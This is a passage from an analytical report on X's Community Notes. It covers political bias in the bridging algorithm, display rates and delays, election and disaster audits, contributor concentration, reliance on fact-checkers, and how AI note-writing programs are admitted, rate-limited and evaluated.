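Negative factors were associated with right-wing posts in every country, although the model could have assigned the signs either way. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute this consistency to the many contributors who rate notes from several countries. For instance, 59.6% of those who had rated a Japanese note had also rated an American one, so the model has to place everyone on a common axis.

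The test is limited to authors who follow at least three members of parliament, and their politics are probably easier to detect than other people's. The researchers also fitted a single model to all the ratings, whereas X combines several. Finally, ratings alone cannot determine where a scale's neutral point lies, even if the scale puts accounts in the right order.

### Why divisive posts get fewer notes

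The model's viewpoint factor captures the main political division, so when raters split along that division, the factor accounts for the split. The note's intercept then stays low and the note stays hidden, even if it is correct. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti therefore call the shortage of notes on polarising posts a result of the design.

They compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same period, a month before each vote to a week after.

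| Election | Election notes displayed | All notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

In the United States, X displayed election notes less than half as often as notes in general, and in the other three countries about three-quarters as often. It displayed 5.5% of American notes about Israel and Palestine, compared with 39.0% of those about scams and impersonation.

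Prominent political accounts show the same pattern. Among posts for which contributors had proposed a note, X had displayed one on only 2.6% of those by its owner, Elon Musk, and 0.1% of those by Kamala Harris's campaign, compared with 33.1% for one popular conspiracy account. These percentages exclude deleted posts, so an account that deletes a post whenever a note appears would seem to receive notes rarely.

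The term "undermoderated" implies that election notes deserve to appear as often as other notes, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not check whether the election notes were accurate. Contributors may write worse notes about politics. In the United States, the United Kingdom and France, the word "opinion" was more common in hidden notes than in displayed ones, which suggests that some hidden notes were about opinions rather than facts. The algorithm must withhold some accurate notes on divisive subjects, but these figures do not show how many.

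X has some control over how many notes it withholds, because it sets the display threshold and the penalties in the model. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti describe the five-to-one ratio between those penalties as arbitrary.

The data do not suggest that the algorithm favours either party. Among surviving American posts with a proposed note, 12.9% of those by right-leaning authors had a displayed note, compared with 8.3% of those by left-leaning authors. But left-leaning authors seem to delete their posts more often after a note appears, at an estimated rate of 45.2%, compared with 35.9% for right-leaning authors. For deleted posts, the researchers guessed the author's politics from the sign of the viewpoint factor. After allowing for deletions, the shares with a displayed note are roughly 16% for right-leaning authors and 12% for left-leaning authors, a narrower gap. Across all notes, those with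 positive and negative factors were about equally likely to appear.

### What share of notes appears

In July 2025, *More than 90% of X's Community Notes are never published* (Chopra, 2025) reported on a study of 1.76 million notes by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA). Estimates of the share of notes shown range from about 4% to 13%, depending on the notes and period studied.

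| Source | Notes counted | Period | Share displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Those calling a post misleading | January 2021 to March 2025 | 12.0% |
| Chuai and colleagues | Those that X displayed at any time | Late 2022 to mid-2024 | 10.0% |
| Chopra, on DDIA | English | 2023 | 9.5% |
| | English | Early 2025 | 4.9% |
| | Spanish | 2023 | 3.6% |
| | Spanish | Early 2025 | 7.1% |
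| *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* | All | March 2024 (peak) | 13.1% |
| | All | May 2025 | 8.2% |
| Andreou and Sirivianos | All published data | To mid-2026 | 10.85% |

Much of the variation comes from which notes each study counts. In about 27% of notes, the writer argues that the post needs no correction, and X never displays these notes. Including them would lower the share of notes shown in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's study from 12.0% to about 8.7%, which is consistent with DDIA's finding that more than 90% of notes never appear.

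Counting posts instead of notes gives a higher figure, because contributors often propose several notes for the same post. In the data that Chuai and colleagues used, X displayed 10.0% of the notes, but 15.1% of the posts had a displayed note at some point. The figure also depends on when the notes are counted, because only 7.0% of them appeared and kept their status.

Language and period explain more of the variation. The share of English notes that X displayed roughly halved between 2023 and early 2025, while the Spanish share roughly doubled. Very active contributors can also distort the average. The most prolific writer in English was a bot-like account that had submitted more than 43,000 notes about cryptocurrency scams, of which X displayed 3.1%.

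Notes can stay hidden because they have too few ratings, as well as because raters disagree. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 16.9% of notes had fewer than five ratings, too few for the algorithm to score them. DDIA described a "visibility bottleneck", in which the number of notes grows faster than contributors can rate them. X could reduce this bottleneck by showing unrated notes to more contributors, without relaxing its requirement for agreement.

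Many misleading posts never attract a proposed note, so none of these percentages is the share of misleading posts that X corrects. Users can request a note, but contributors had proposed notes for only 12.5% of the posts with requests. Even among posts with requests from at least five people, only 17.1% got a displayed note.

### How long notes take

For notes displayed between January and March 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a median delay of 15 hours and 17 minutes after the post. De la Fuente and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, found a median of 15.6 hours for the year to March 2025. Delays appear to have shortened slightly from the median of 18.1 hours mentioned above for an earlier period, but the studies used different sets of posts. All these figures predate the faster scoring that X announced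 in November 2025.

DDIA's figure for 2025 is far longer, at 14 days, because it is a mean rather than a median. If nine notes appear after 15 hours and a tenth appears on an old post after 135 days, the median delay is 15 hours but the mean is 14 days. The median better reflects how long a typical displayed note takes. DDIA's mean had fallen from more than 100 days in 2022, perhaps mostly because fewer notes now appear on very old posts.

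Most of the delay seems to come before anyone writes the note. Half of the notes displayed in early 2025 qualified within 4 hours and 47 minutes of submission, about ten hours less than the median delay measured from the post. Faster scoring can therefore remove only part of the delay. Finding misleading posts sooner would probably save more time, and AI note writers may help with that.

Political disagreement does not appear to make displayed notes slower. De la Fuente and colleagues found a median delay of 13.2 hours on political posts and 16.8 hours on others. Contributors may notice political posts sooner. But the comparison includes only notes that were eventually shown, so it does not show how many political notes were still waiting when their posts stopped spreading.

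### Why some notes disappear

Chuai and colleagues found that 30.2% of the displayed notes they studied later disappeared as new ratings arrived. Notes were more likely to disappear from posts about health or politics, posts by influential accounts and posts by left-leaning authors.

To find out why notes disappeared, Chuai and colleagues compared contributors' rating histories with those of each note's writer and tracked how ratings changed once the note was public. The number of ratings rose sharply, with more favourable ratings from contributors who usually agreed with the writer and more unfavourable ones from those who usually disagreed. The researchers estimated what would have happened without this change and concluded that ratings from those who usually disagreed contributed substantially to the disappearances.

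Notes could be disappearing because partisans are removing good ones, or because a larger group of raters is correcting a mistake. A note with only a handful of ratings may pass by luck, and its score becomes more reliable as people outside the first group rate it. Chuai and colleagues did not check whether the notes that disappeared were accurate, so their data don't show which explanation is more common.

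Some users clearly try to have notes on their posts removed. De la Fuente and colleagues describe an influencer with more than 100,000 followers who claimed that Hurricane Milton was manufactured, then asked followers to vote against the note on the post. Within an hour the note received a surge of unhelpful ratings, and it later disappeared. Another user made similar requests 24 times in 2024, and half of those posts no longer show a note, compared with the usual 30.2%. But prominent political accounts lose notes more often anyway, so the requests may explain only part of the difference.

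Chuai and colleagues' data on note disappearances end in mid-2024, before X documented the waiting period it now uses to reduce them. Repeating the study with newer data would show whether the waiting period has helped.

### Audits of elections and disasters

Several organisations have collected false posts about a particular event and counted how many had a displayed note. This approach includes posts for which nobody proposed a note, but the result depends on which posts the organisation picks.

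De la Fuente and colleagues collected 50 popular posts with false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, which struck the United States in autumn 2024. Together, the posts had more than 111 million views. They also collected 50 popular posts with false claims about who had shot at Donald Trump on 13 July 2024, which had more than 18 million views. The table shows the study's percentages as approximate numbers of posts.

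| | Displayed note | Proposed note only | No proposed note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes | 5 | 22 | 23 |
| Trump shooting | 10 | 6 | 34 |

After the hurricanes, the notes that were displayed took a median of 46 hours to appear, although that figure is based on only five posts. The proposed notes that stayed hidden may have lacked ratings, lacked agreement or been of poor quality. Bridging cannot explain why the posts in the last column showed no note, because nobody had proposed one. After the shooting, this lack of proposed notes was the main problem, so a more lenient scoring rule would have led to corrections on few of the posts.

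An audit of misleading posts about the 2024 US presidential election looked more closely at selection. Fortune (2024) reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group critical of X, had examined 283 such posts and that 209 of them (74%) displayed no accurate note. According to VOA, the US broadcaster, CCDH said that notes were available for these 209 posts, which together had 2.2 billion views. X's contributors had evidently written notes, but the notes had not gained enough agreement to be shown.

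In October 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, examined false claims about the US midterm elections. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) quotes its conclusion that X failed to flag 93.1% of "false claims". But IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) explains that the figure refers to sampled posts, not separate claims. Thirteen posts had notes, which implies a sample of about 188. The posts repeated 27 false claims, and for 23 of these, none of the sampled posts had a note. At least four of the claims came from Musk's account.

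NewsGuard chose both the claims and the posts, and the news reports do not explain how. EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026) adds that the AFP news agency's report of the figure did not detail the calculation. The 93.1% combines posts that had no proposed note with posts whose proposed notes failed to win agreement, and it is unclear how many were in each group. NewsGuard sells reliability ratings made by professionals, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, though this does not make its count wrong.

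CCDH's 74% covers only posts with available notes, while NewsGuard's 93.1% seems to come from a sample without that condition. NewsGuard also published its count before the election, so some notes may have appeared later. The higher figure therefore does not show that Community Notes got worse after 2024.

All these auditors looked for false, widely shared posts, and such posts about elections and disasters are probably among the hardest for raters to agree on. Their results show that Community Notes leaves many prominent falsehoods uncorrected, but not what share of all misleading posts it leaves uncorrected. Estimating that share would require a random sample of posts and a politically mixed panel to judge which were misleading.

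### False notes shown and true notes withheld

An algorithm that selects notes can show a false note or withhold a true one. These errors need to be measured separately because a stricter threshold usually reduces the number of false notes shown but increases the number of true notes withheld.

The best-known evidence on false notes comes from an earlier study of notes on COVID-19 vaccine misinformation. De la Fuente and colleagues report that it found 97% of them accurate. Scientists largely agreed on the main facts about the vaccines, and contributors could cite plenty of official sources, so notes about a breaking story or a disputed statistic may be less accurate.

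Twitter's own check had a similar result on a wider range of subjects. Wojcik and colleagues removed three notes, roughly 5% of the original set, from their April 2022 survey because of factual errors. The original set included some notes slightly below the display threshold, so the error rate among displayed notes could have been lower.

In 2025, de la Fuente and colleagues reviewed the 50 notes with the most helpful ratings, using X's own criteria. Most used neutral language, and more than three-quarters were easy to understand, addressed the post's claim and gave important context. But only 64% cited a broad range of reliable sources. Typical displayed notes may be worse, since these 50 were the most popular. The researchers also found dozens of references to Russian propaganda sites in displayed notes, which shows that approval from both sides does not guarantee good sources. A note that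 links to such a site can still be accurate, since its writer may be identifying where a claim came from.

The evidence that X withholds true notes is stronger. De la Fuente and colleagues reviewed the 25 proposed notes with the most votes in their material on the 2024 US elections. They judged 11 to be accurate, necessary and consistent with X's standards, but X had published only two. The notes it withheld included corrections to the claim that the 2020 election was stolen. The sample is small, the notes were heavily contested and a single organisation judged them, so the proportion would probably differ for other notes.

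In 2026, a rumour spread on X that Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of the 24,000 votes in a batch of ballots. DiResta reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that contributors wrote fifty notes to correct it, but none appeared because raters could not agree on verifiable facts. The number of notes may have made the problem worse by spreading the available ratings across too many of them.

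In a simulation, researchers decide in advance which notes are helpful, so they can measure the algorithm's errors without arguing over which notes are true. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* used this approach and found that the algorithm suppressed a substantial fraction of the helpful notes, though the fraction depends on how the simulated raters behave.

Withholding a false note does not always stop it from spreading. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a proposed note that wrongly claimed an MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. X's algorithm never approved the note, but it still reached a large audience through screenshots and a post by Senator Ted Cruz, who repeated the claim and later deleted the post.

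### The same trade-off in Facebook links

The simple bridging rule that Milli and colleagues tested on 70 million Facebook links raised the quality of sources but could push down controversial topics.

Suppose a feed in the town has three posts. A post about a new bakery gets 80% approval in each camp, a fair report on the proposed car ban gets 45% in each, and a furious attack on drivers gets 90% in one camp and 5% in the other. If each post is scored by its lowest approval rate, the bakery post gets 0.80, the report 0.45 and the attack 0.05. Bridging ranks the report well above the attack, which is the improvement in quality that Milli and colleagues found. But the bakery post ranks higher still, and if there are enough posts like it, nobody will see anything about the car ban.

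Milli and colleagues propose ranking posts within each topic. The fair report would compete only with other posts about traffic, and would rank first of the two here. The platform would still have to decide how much of the feed to give to traffic, either by setting a share for each topic or by using readers' existing interests. Bridging cannot decide this, because it compares only how people respond to the posts.

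This remedy is harder to apply to notes. A feed ranks posts against each other, so moving one up moves another down, but a note appears only if its score passes a fixed threshold. To show the same share of election notes as of other notes, X would have to lower the threshold for elections. It would then be accepting less agreement between raters on the subject where a mistake could do the most harm.

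### The case for strict selection

Community Notes may have to show few notes to keep people's trust. De la Fuente and colleagues call this the trust-consensus paradox. They find that people across the political spectrum appear to trust Community Notes, including some who have been corrected themselves, and suggest that this trust could decline if notes appeared more often on controversial posts. Wojcik and colleagues made a similar judgement when they designed the algorithm to keep poor notes off the site, even if that meant hiding some good ones.

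The review of 25 heavily rated election notes supports this caution. Eleven met the standard, so if X had displayed them all, readers would also have seen 14 that fell short. A reader who saw several bad notes about their own party might start to ignore the good ones too.

It is unclear how much trust X would lose if it slightly lowered its threshold for showing notes. Drolsbach and colleagues found that notes did better than plain warnings because of the explanations in them, which suggests that trust does not depend entirely on strict selection. But their participants saw only notes that had already passed X's test. A direct experiment would show people several weeks of notes chosen with different thresholds, then measure how much they trusted the next note.

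Strict selection also has a drawback that grows over time. According to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, contributors whose notes never appear are less likely to continue. The share of writers still active six months after their first note fell from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024. If good writers leave because notes on divisive subjects seem unlikely to be shown, coverage of those subjects will fall further.

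Citing professional fact-checks may allow more notes to be displayed without lowering the threshold. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that only 3.5% of proposed notes cited one. In the United States, X displayed 21.3% of the notes that cited a fact-check, a significantly higher share than average. It displayed 26.9% of those by writers on the right of the viewpoint axis and 17.6% of those by writers on the left. De la Fuente and colleagues cite a study by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita, in which notes linking to a fact-checker appeared 90 minutes earlier on average.

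The fact-checks may not be the cause, since professionals tend to write about claims they can settle, and careful contributors may be more likely to cite fact-checks. But the figures suggest that platforms would lose something by replacing professionals with the crowd. TikTok has kept its fact-checkers and added a crowdsourced system called Footnotes. Meta ended its professional fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025. In September 2026, it began testing its own Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, as a step towards replacing fact-checkers there too, according to The Straits Times. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, has said that notes are not an adequate replacement.

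### What Meta and TikTok withhold from auditors

Outsiders could carry out most of these audits only because X publishes its algorithm, notes and ratings. The published data include each post's ID number but not its text or author, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti had to collect the posts themselves and could not recover those that users had deleted.

Meta and TikTok reveal much less. De la Fuente and colleagues reported in December 2025 that neither company had published its programme's algorithm or given the public access to notes and contributors' ratings. Meta based its system on X's open-source code, but outsiders cannot check what it has changed. In September 2025, a Meta executive said that more than 70,000 contributors had written over 15,000 notes and that 6% of these had appeared. That would be about 900 notes, but nobody outside the company can verify the figures.

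The 2026 midterms were the first nationwide US vote since Meta dropped its American fact-checkers. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, reviewed how Meta's notes performed and found that amateurs behaved differently from professionals. Such a review can describe individual notes, but researchers need the full set of ratings to estimate how many sound notes Meta withheld, or to test whether the people who approved the published notes really disagree about politics.

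## Records of who writes and rates notes

X gives each contributor a lasting pseudonym in its public data, so researchers can follow how the same person writes and rates notes over time. They can use these records to partly test the argument that people adapt to whatever a system rewards. If the argument is right, contributors should have become less partisan after Birdwatch replaced its supermajority rule with bridging in early 2022.

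### Did bridging make contributors less partisan?

Allen, Martel and Rand showed in 2022 that, under the old rule, contributors tended to approve of notes from their own side and reject notes from the other. To see whether this changed, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri compared English-language notes from the eight months before the switch with those from the seven months after in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*. They added the two periods together to get totals of 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors, so anyone active in both periods is counted twice.

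For each period, the researchers drew a network of who approved of whose notes. A link between a rater and a writer is positive if the rater usually found the writer's notes helpful, and negative if the rater usually did not. One rating is not enough for a link, but two "helpful" or two "not helpful" ratings are.

They then calculated two measures. Antagonism is the share of links that are negative, and it rose from 0.320 to 0.390. Alignment measures how neatly contributors divide into two camps. A computer looks for the division with the fewest misfits, which are negative links within a camp or positive links between camps. The researchers compare that number with the average for networks in which they have shuffled the positive and negative signs at random:

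Alignment = 1 − (misfits in the real network / average misfits after shuffling)

Alignment was 0.74 before the switch, meaning the real network had 260 misfits for every 1,000 in the average shuffled network. Afterwards it was 0.649, or about 351 misfits per 1,000, so the camps had become less distinct but were still easy to see.

Contributors therefore disapproved of one another's notes more often, but their disapproval was less divided between two camps. This could be what advocates of bridging want. When a conservative rates a sloppy note by another conservative "not helpful", antagonism rises and alignment falls. Antagonism here also has little to do with dislike, because contributors rate the note rather than its writer.

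However, growth in the number of contributors could produce the same pattern without anyone changing their behaviour. The number of people rating notes more than doubled between the two periods, from 6,155 to 12,813. If the early contributors were mostly committed partisans, while many newcomers cared more about scams and hoaxes, the newcomers' ratings would not follow party lines and alignment would fall. If the newcomers were also harder to please, antagonism would rise.

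To check whether newcomers explained the change, Bertani and colleagues removed everyone from the second network who was not in the first. Alignment was then even lower (0.620) and antagonism even higher (0.446), so newcomers cannot be the whole explanation. But the first network still included people who later left, and if the most partisan contributors left, alignment would fall anyway.

In a stricter check limited to people who had rated notes in both periods, viewpoint factors also became less clearly split into two clusters, though the change was smaller than in the full sample. Some contributors probably became less partisan, and turnover probably explains the rest of the change. The researchers had no comparison group, and Twitter expanded the programme when it changed the rule, so they cannot say how much of the change was due to bridging.

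They suggest that antagonism rose because marking notes as unhelpful is an easy way to earn the right to write notes. But Twitter introduced the scores that reward such ratings only around September 2022, the last month of their data, so this incentive can explain little of the increase.

It is also uncertain whether people wrote better notes. Bertani and colleagues drew 80 notes at random from each period and had ten outside judges rate each one. The average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8 on a scale from −100 (every judge found the note unhelpful) to +100 (every judge found it helpful), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). The researchers would have needed about 270 notes from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of that size.

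### A small group writes most of the notes

*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025, since updated) reports that about 1.4 million people had written or rated at least one note by June 2026. About 605,000 people were active in a month, but only around 40,000 of them wrote any notes. Wikipedia, by comparison, has more than 250,000 active editors a month.

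Even among those writers, a small minority produces much of what readers see. Since 2024, the top 1% of authors have written 36% of all helpful notes, and the top 7.5% have written half. In 2024 alone, the top 1% wrote almost a third, according to Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI*. AI accounts, which can write hundreds of notes a day, may explain part of the increase.

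Some heavy contributors have commercial motives. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reports in *The top Community Notes contributor is an antivirus startup* that the most active account is tied to a company that sells protection against cryptocurrency scams. The account automatically adds notes to posts promoting such scams. These notes may be useful, but they also show how much one organisation's interests can influence which subjects get attention.

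Concentration among raters is more worrying than among writers, because raters decide which notes appear. According to *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026), a small minority of raters supplies a disproportionate share of the ratings. This concentration grew in the programme's early years and then levelled off. Adjusting for raters' viewpoint and leniency limits the damage, but a very active rater still influences many more notes than an occasional one.

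Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes an apparent case of political manipulation, in which a coordinated effort seems to have removed notes from posts linked to a British party more often than usual. Nobody has established who was behind it. The case suggests that the risk identified in mathematical analyses of small coordinated groups is real, but a single case is little evidence of how common such operations are.

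#### Why writers stay or leave

The share of new writers who stay for six months or a full year has fallen. Of those who wrote their first note in the first half of 2023, 46% were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. Until 2024, X could open the programme to new countries to replace the people who left, but it now admits users everywhere.

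Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tested whether publication encourages people to stay by comparing newcomers whose first note scored just above the display threshold with those whose first note scored just below it. Publication raised the chance of writing another note by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, from about 69%. The interval runs from a drop of 3.3 points to a rise of 23.5, so the effect could be zero or quite large. The researchers say at one point that a first publication is not a significant factor in whether people continue, but the result is too imprecise to support that.

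For a short time in May 2025, a fault hid all notes on X, and the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level. The visibility of notes therefore seems to matter to many contributors, although some may not have noticed the fault.

Partisanship is another motive. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite evidence that people join partly to correct those they disagree with. Bridging can still work when writers have this motive, because their notes have to satisfy both sides. The greater risk is that one side loses interest, leaving fewer of its members to correct the other side's posts and rate the notes on them.

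### Reliance on professional fact-checkers

Volunteers seldom link to professional fact-checks, though how often they do varies greatly by language. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes: Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages*, examined 671,358 notes from September 2024 to June 2025. They found that 3.2% linked to at least one of 185 organisations certified by the International Fact-Checking Network. X rated 12.7% of the notes with such links helpful, compared with 8.1% of the others.

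| Language | Notes | Rated helpful | Citing a professional fact-checker | Rated helpful when citing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 413,950 | 7.8% | 3.2% | 13.8% |
| Spanish | 62,753 | 9.2% | 3.3% | 10.8% |
| Japanese | 58,776 | 11.6% | 1.7% | 25.2% |
| French | 34,576 | 11.2% | 5.3% | 13.3% |
| German | 14,891 | 7.1% | 3.5% | 8.3% |
| Italian | 3,224 | 8.0% | 11.2% | 6.9% |
| Arabic | 2,269 | 7.3% | 1.4% | 18.8% |
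| Indonesian | 1,148 | 12.8% | 8.3% | 13.7% |

Italian writers cite fact-checkers most often, but this doesn't seem to make their notes more likely to be rated helpful. Only 24% of their citations include an Italian-language organisation, so many readers may be unable to check the source. But Japanese raters don't seem to mind foreign sources, and the Italian result could be due to chance, since it is based on about 25 helpful notes out of 360. The Arabic figure is based on only six helpful notes.

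Counting links to fact-checks probably understates how much volunteers rely on professional fact-checkers. A volunteer can learn from a fact-check that a photograph is old, then cite the original photograph instead of the fact-check. Such notes would be harder to write if fact-checkers closed. Stewart and colleagues point out that Meta was one of fact-checkers' two largest sources of income in 2024, and that 24 languages have only one certified organisation. By replacing fact-checkers with notes, Meta may therefore weaken a source that the notes depend on.

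Participation is also uneven in the same data, with five languages accounting for over 90% of notes. German and Italian users got access at the same time and are similarly active on X, yet German notes outnumber Italian ones nearly five to one. Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had none rated helpful. X has separate scoring models to help smaller communities, but they cannot make up for a lack of writers and raters.

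### How AI programs earn the right to write

AI programs could supply some of the missing notes. X admitted the first ones in September 2025, through an interface that anyone can apply to use. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and four colleagues (2026) explain how the system works. All six work on Community Notes for X's parent company, SpaceXAI.

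A new program starts by writing practice notes that no contributor sees. To graduate, its latest 50 notes must pass three automatic tests:

- At least 95% must have links that load.
- A classifier must find at least 98% free of harassment and abuse.
- A language model trained on past ratings must predict that enough of them would be helpful, judging by whether they address the post's claim without giving opinions. At least 30% must score above the weakest fifth of previous helpful notes, and no more than 30% may score below the weakest twentieth.

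None of these tests checks whether a note is true, since a false note can be polite and relevant, and a link can load without supporting the note's claim. Of the 65 accounts that began the process, 32 later published notes for contributors to rate, and 19 of those were still active in June 2026.

X then limits how much each program can write, according to its recent success:

Hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) / all notes counted

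A program's hit rate is its number of helpful notes minus its number of unhelpful notes, divided by the total number of notes counted. If 15 of 100 notes are helpful and 5 are unhelpful, the hit rate is 10%. The main calculation covers two weeks and leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that writing about obscure posts doesn't lower a program's rate.

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
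|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

Raising the hit rate from 10% to 20% increases the quota tenfold. X also caps AI programs at five times their recent daily average, with a minimum of five notes, so they cannot reach the highest quota immediately. A program can write only five notes a day if three of its last five decided notes were unhelpful, and only two if eight of its last ten were. Human writers have no such formula. Their average hit rate is about 1.4%, which would earn an AI program the minimum of five notes a day.

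X also decides which posts the programs can write about. It offers them posts on which users have requested a note or asked a question such as "@grok is this true?". Programs with a good record get access to larger selections, where posts appear sooner but fewer of them need a note.

People still decide which notes are shown. AI notes go through the same scoring as human ones, and contributors see them labeled as AI-generated. Miller and colleagues say that a note generally needs at least ten ratings to be displayed, so AI programs can add notes much faster than volunteers can rate them.

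### Share, success rate and speed

AI writers went from a small minority to about half of all displayed notes in less than a year.

| Source | Period | Whose notes | Share of proposed notes | Share of displayed notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia Journalism Review | Late 2025 | Eight AI accounts | – | 5–10% |
| R Street | September 2025 to March 2026 | 24 AI accounts | 7.4% | 13.9% |
| Miller and colleagues | June 2026 | X's own AI writer | 41% | 52% |
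| Indicator | 2026 | Eight AI accounts | – | 50% |

The second row comes from *AI Writers on Community Notes*, in which the US think tank R Street evaluated 423,915 notes. The last row comes from Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. Indicator also runs an *AI Community Notes tracker*, which shows the share of published notes that AI accounts write alone or with people.

R Street found that 18.0% of AI notes were displayed, compared with 8.9% of human notes. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people because nearly 18% of human notes argue that a post is not misleading, and X never displays those, while AI programs can write only about posts they consider misleading. Excluding the human notes that X never displays would raise the human rate to about 11%.

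R Street also calculated a "verdict success rate", the share of notes rated helpful among those rated either helpful or unhelpful. It was 88.8% for AI and 68.5% for people. This measure excludes every note that lacked ratings or divided the two sides, so it is weak evidence about the disputed subjects where Community Notes most often fails. For the same reason, R Street is probably too optimistic in projecting that 88% of the 7,040 under-reviewed AI notes would succeed if people rated them. Raters may have skipped many of those notes because they seemed unnecessary.

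Volunteers seem to waste less time on AI notes. R Street counted 304 ratings for every AI note displayed and 908 for every human one. But AI writers often write notes on posts that don't need correcting. "Note not needed" accounted for 50.6% of the unhelpful ratings on AI notes, compared with 42.4% on human notes. One program correctly identified the origin of a meme character but failed to detect that the post was a joke.

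AI's advantage in success rate was smaller in June 2026, when AI was writing far more notes. According to Miller and colleagues, a note from X's AI writer was about 1.6 times as likely to be displayed as one from anyone else, while R Street's AI accounts had been twice as successful as people. The two comparisons cover different accounts, but one would expect the success rate to fall as programs move on from the easiest posts.

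AI writers save time mainly by starting sooner. R Street found that AI notes took a median of 6.0 hours to get a verdict after submission and human notes 6.3 hours, a difference that was not statistically significant. Miller and colleagues found that when X's AI writer and someone else both proposed a note on a post, X's writer was first 60% of the time, not counting notes it later deleted. An earlier start shortens the longer part of the delay, which comes before anyone has written a note. Even so, the median post was already about three hours old when it reached the largest selection of posts offered to AI programs.

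#### Additional notes or replacements?

Daily output of displayed notes rose by 86.0% between September 2025 and September 2026. Miller and colleagues describe AI writing as an addition to human work, but their figures suggest that it has also replaced some. If X's AI writer still produced 52% of displayed notes in September 2026, everyone else's output was about 0.89 times the total a year earlier (0.48 × 1.86), a drop of roughly a tenth, and some of those notes came from other AI programs.

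On 42% of posts with a displayed note, only AI had proposed one. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI note, liked it and so didn't write their own. Some surely did, but others may never have seen the post. On another 30% of these posts, only people had proposed notes, so human writers still cover many posts that AI misses.

A drop in human-written notes would matter less if AI covered the same subjects equally well. Indicator objects that the languages and topics of AI notes reflect how the programs' operators set them up. X's Keith Coleman replied that people clearly value notes from AI. Both claims can be true, since raters can only judge the notes they are shown.

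### Writing for approval

X's program, called the Community Writer, learns from ratings at almost every stage. One model predicts which posts will end up with a displayed note and discards most of the others. Two versions of Grok, the company's language model, do research and write drafts. One of them was trained further on what contributors found helpful. Other models reject drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. After submission, the program checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings.

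This should often favour accuracy, because raters can follow the links and reject mistakes. One of the checks also compares images in a post with screenshots of the cited source, which should catch some errors before anyone sees them. But a mistake that neither side notices doesn't lower the writer's hit rate, while a true correction that one side resents does. Writers therefore have an incentive to be accurate about things raters can easily check, but otherwise to write what both sides will accept.

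Some evidence suggests that AI notes have the qualities that win raters' approval. R Street found that raters who rejected AI notes were 10.8 percentage points less likely to complain of opinion or speculation than those who rejected human notes, and 12.1 points less likely to complain of argumentative or biased language. Neither R Street nor Miller and colleagues had experts check whether the notes were true. Both measured success by raters' verdicts, so their results cannot reveal errors that raters missed.

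Popular AI writers make serious errors. One of the programme's top contributors, an AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle, wrote the note that misdated the video of the Boston protest, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Raters never approved that note. Professional fact-checkers could estimate how many false notes raters do approve by judging a random sample of displayed notes without knowing which ones AI wrote.

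The quotas also discourage work on hard subjects. A program with a hit rate of 20% on celebrity hoaxes but only 5% on election rumours would be allowed 500 notes a day if it specialised in hoaxes and 15 if it specialised in elections. X's own program rules out some difficult posts in advance. In the largest selection, its first filter discarded about a quarter of the posts on which a human note later succeeded.

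R Street's results by subject suggest that AI can help with divisive topics. X displayed 15.8% of AI notes about politics, compared with 5.7% of human ones. For war and conflict, the figures were 13.2% and 7.1%. Calm wording and better sources may explain some of the gap. But the programs chose which posts to write about, so they may have picked political claims that were easier to settle. X could reduce the incentive to avoid hard subjects by calculating a separate hit rate for each topic.

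Some independent operators put accuracy ahead of output. Young's early program, described in *World's First AI Community Note*, checked that the text of the cited page supported the note. Mahadevan's program, run publicly in *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, writes a note only if it finds a fact-check of the exact claim in the post. Such caution limits how much a program can cover and makes it depend on earlier work by professionals.

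### An independent bot in the 2026 midterms

Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumours for several cycles, built an AI note writer for the US midterms and approved each note before submission. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) describes two main problems, the first of which was getting reliable information. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, and election officials often respond to rumours on Facebook or X, where the bot could not read their posts without paying. It had to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish the same facts elsewhere.

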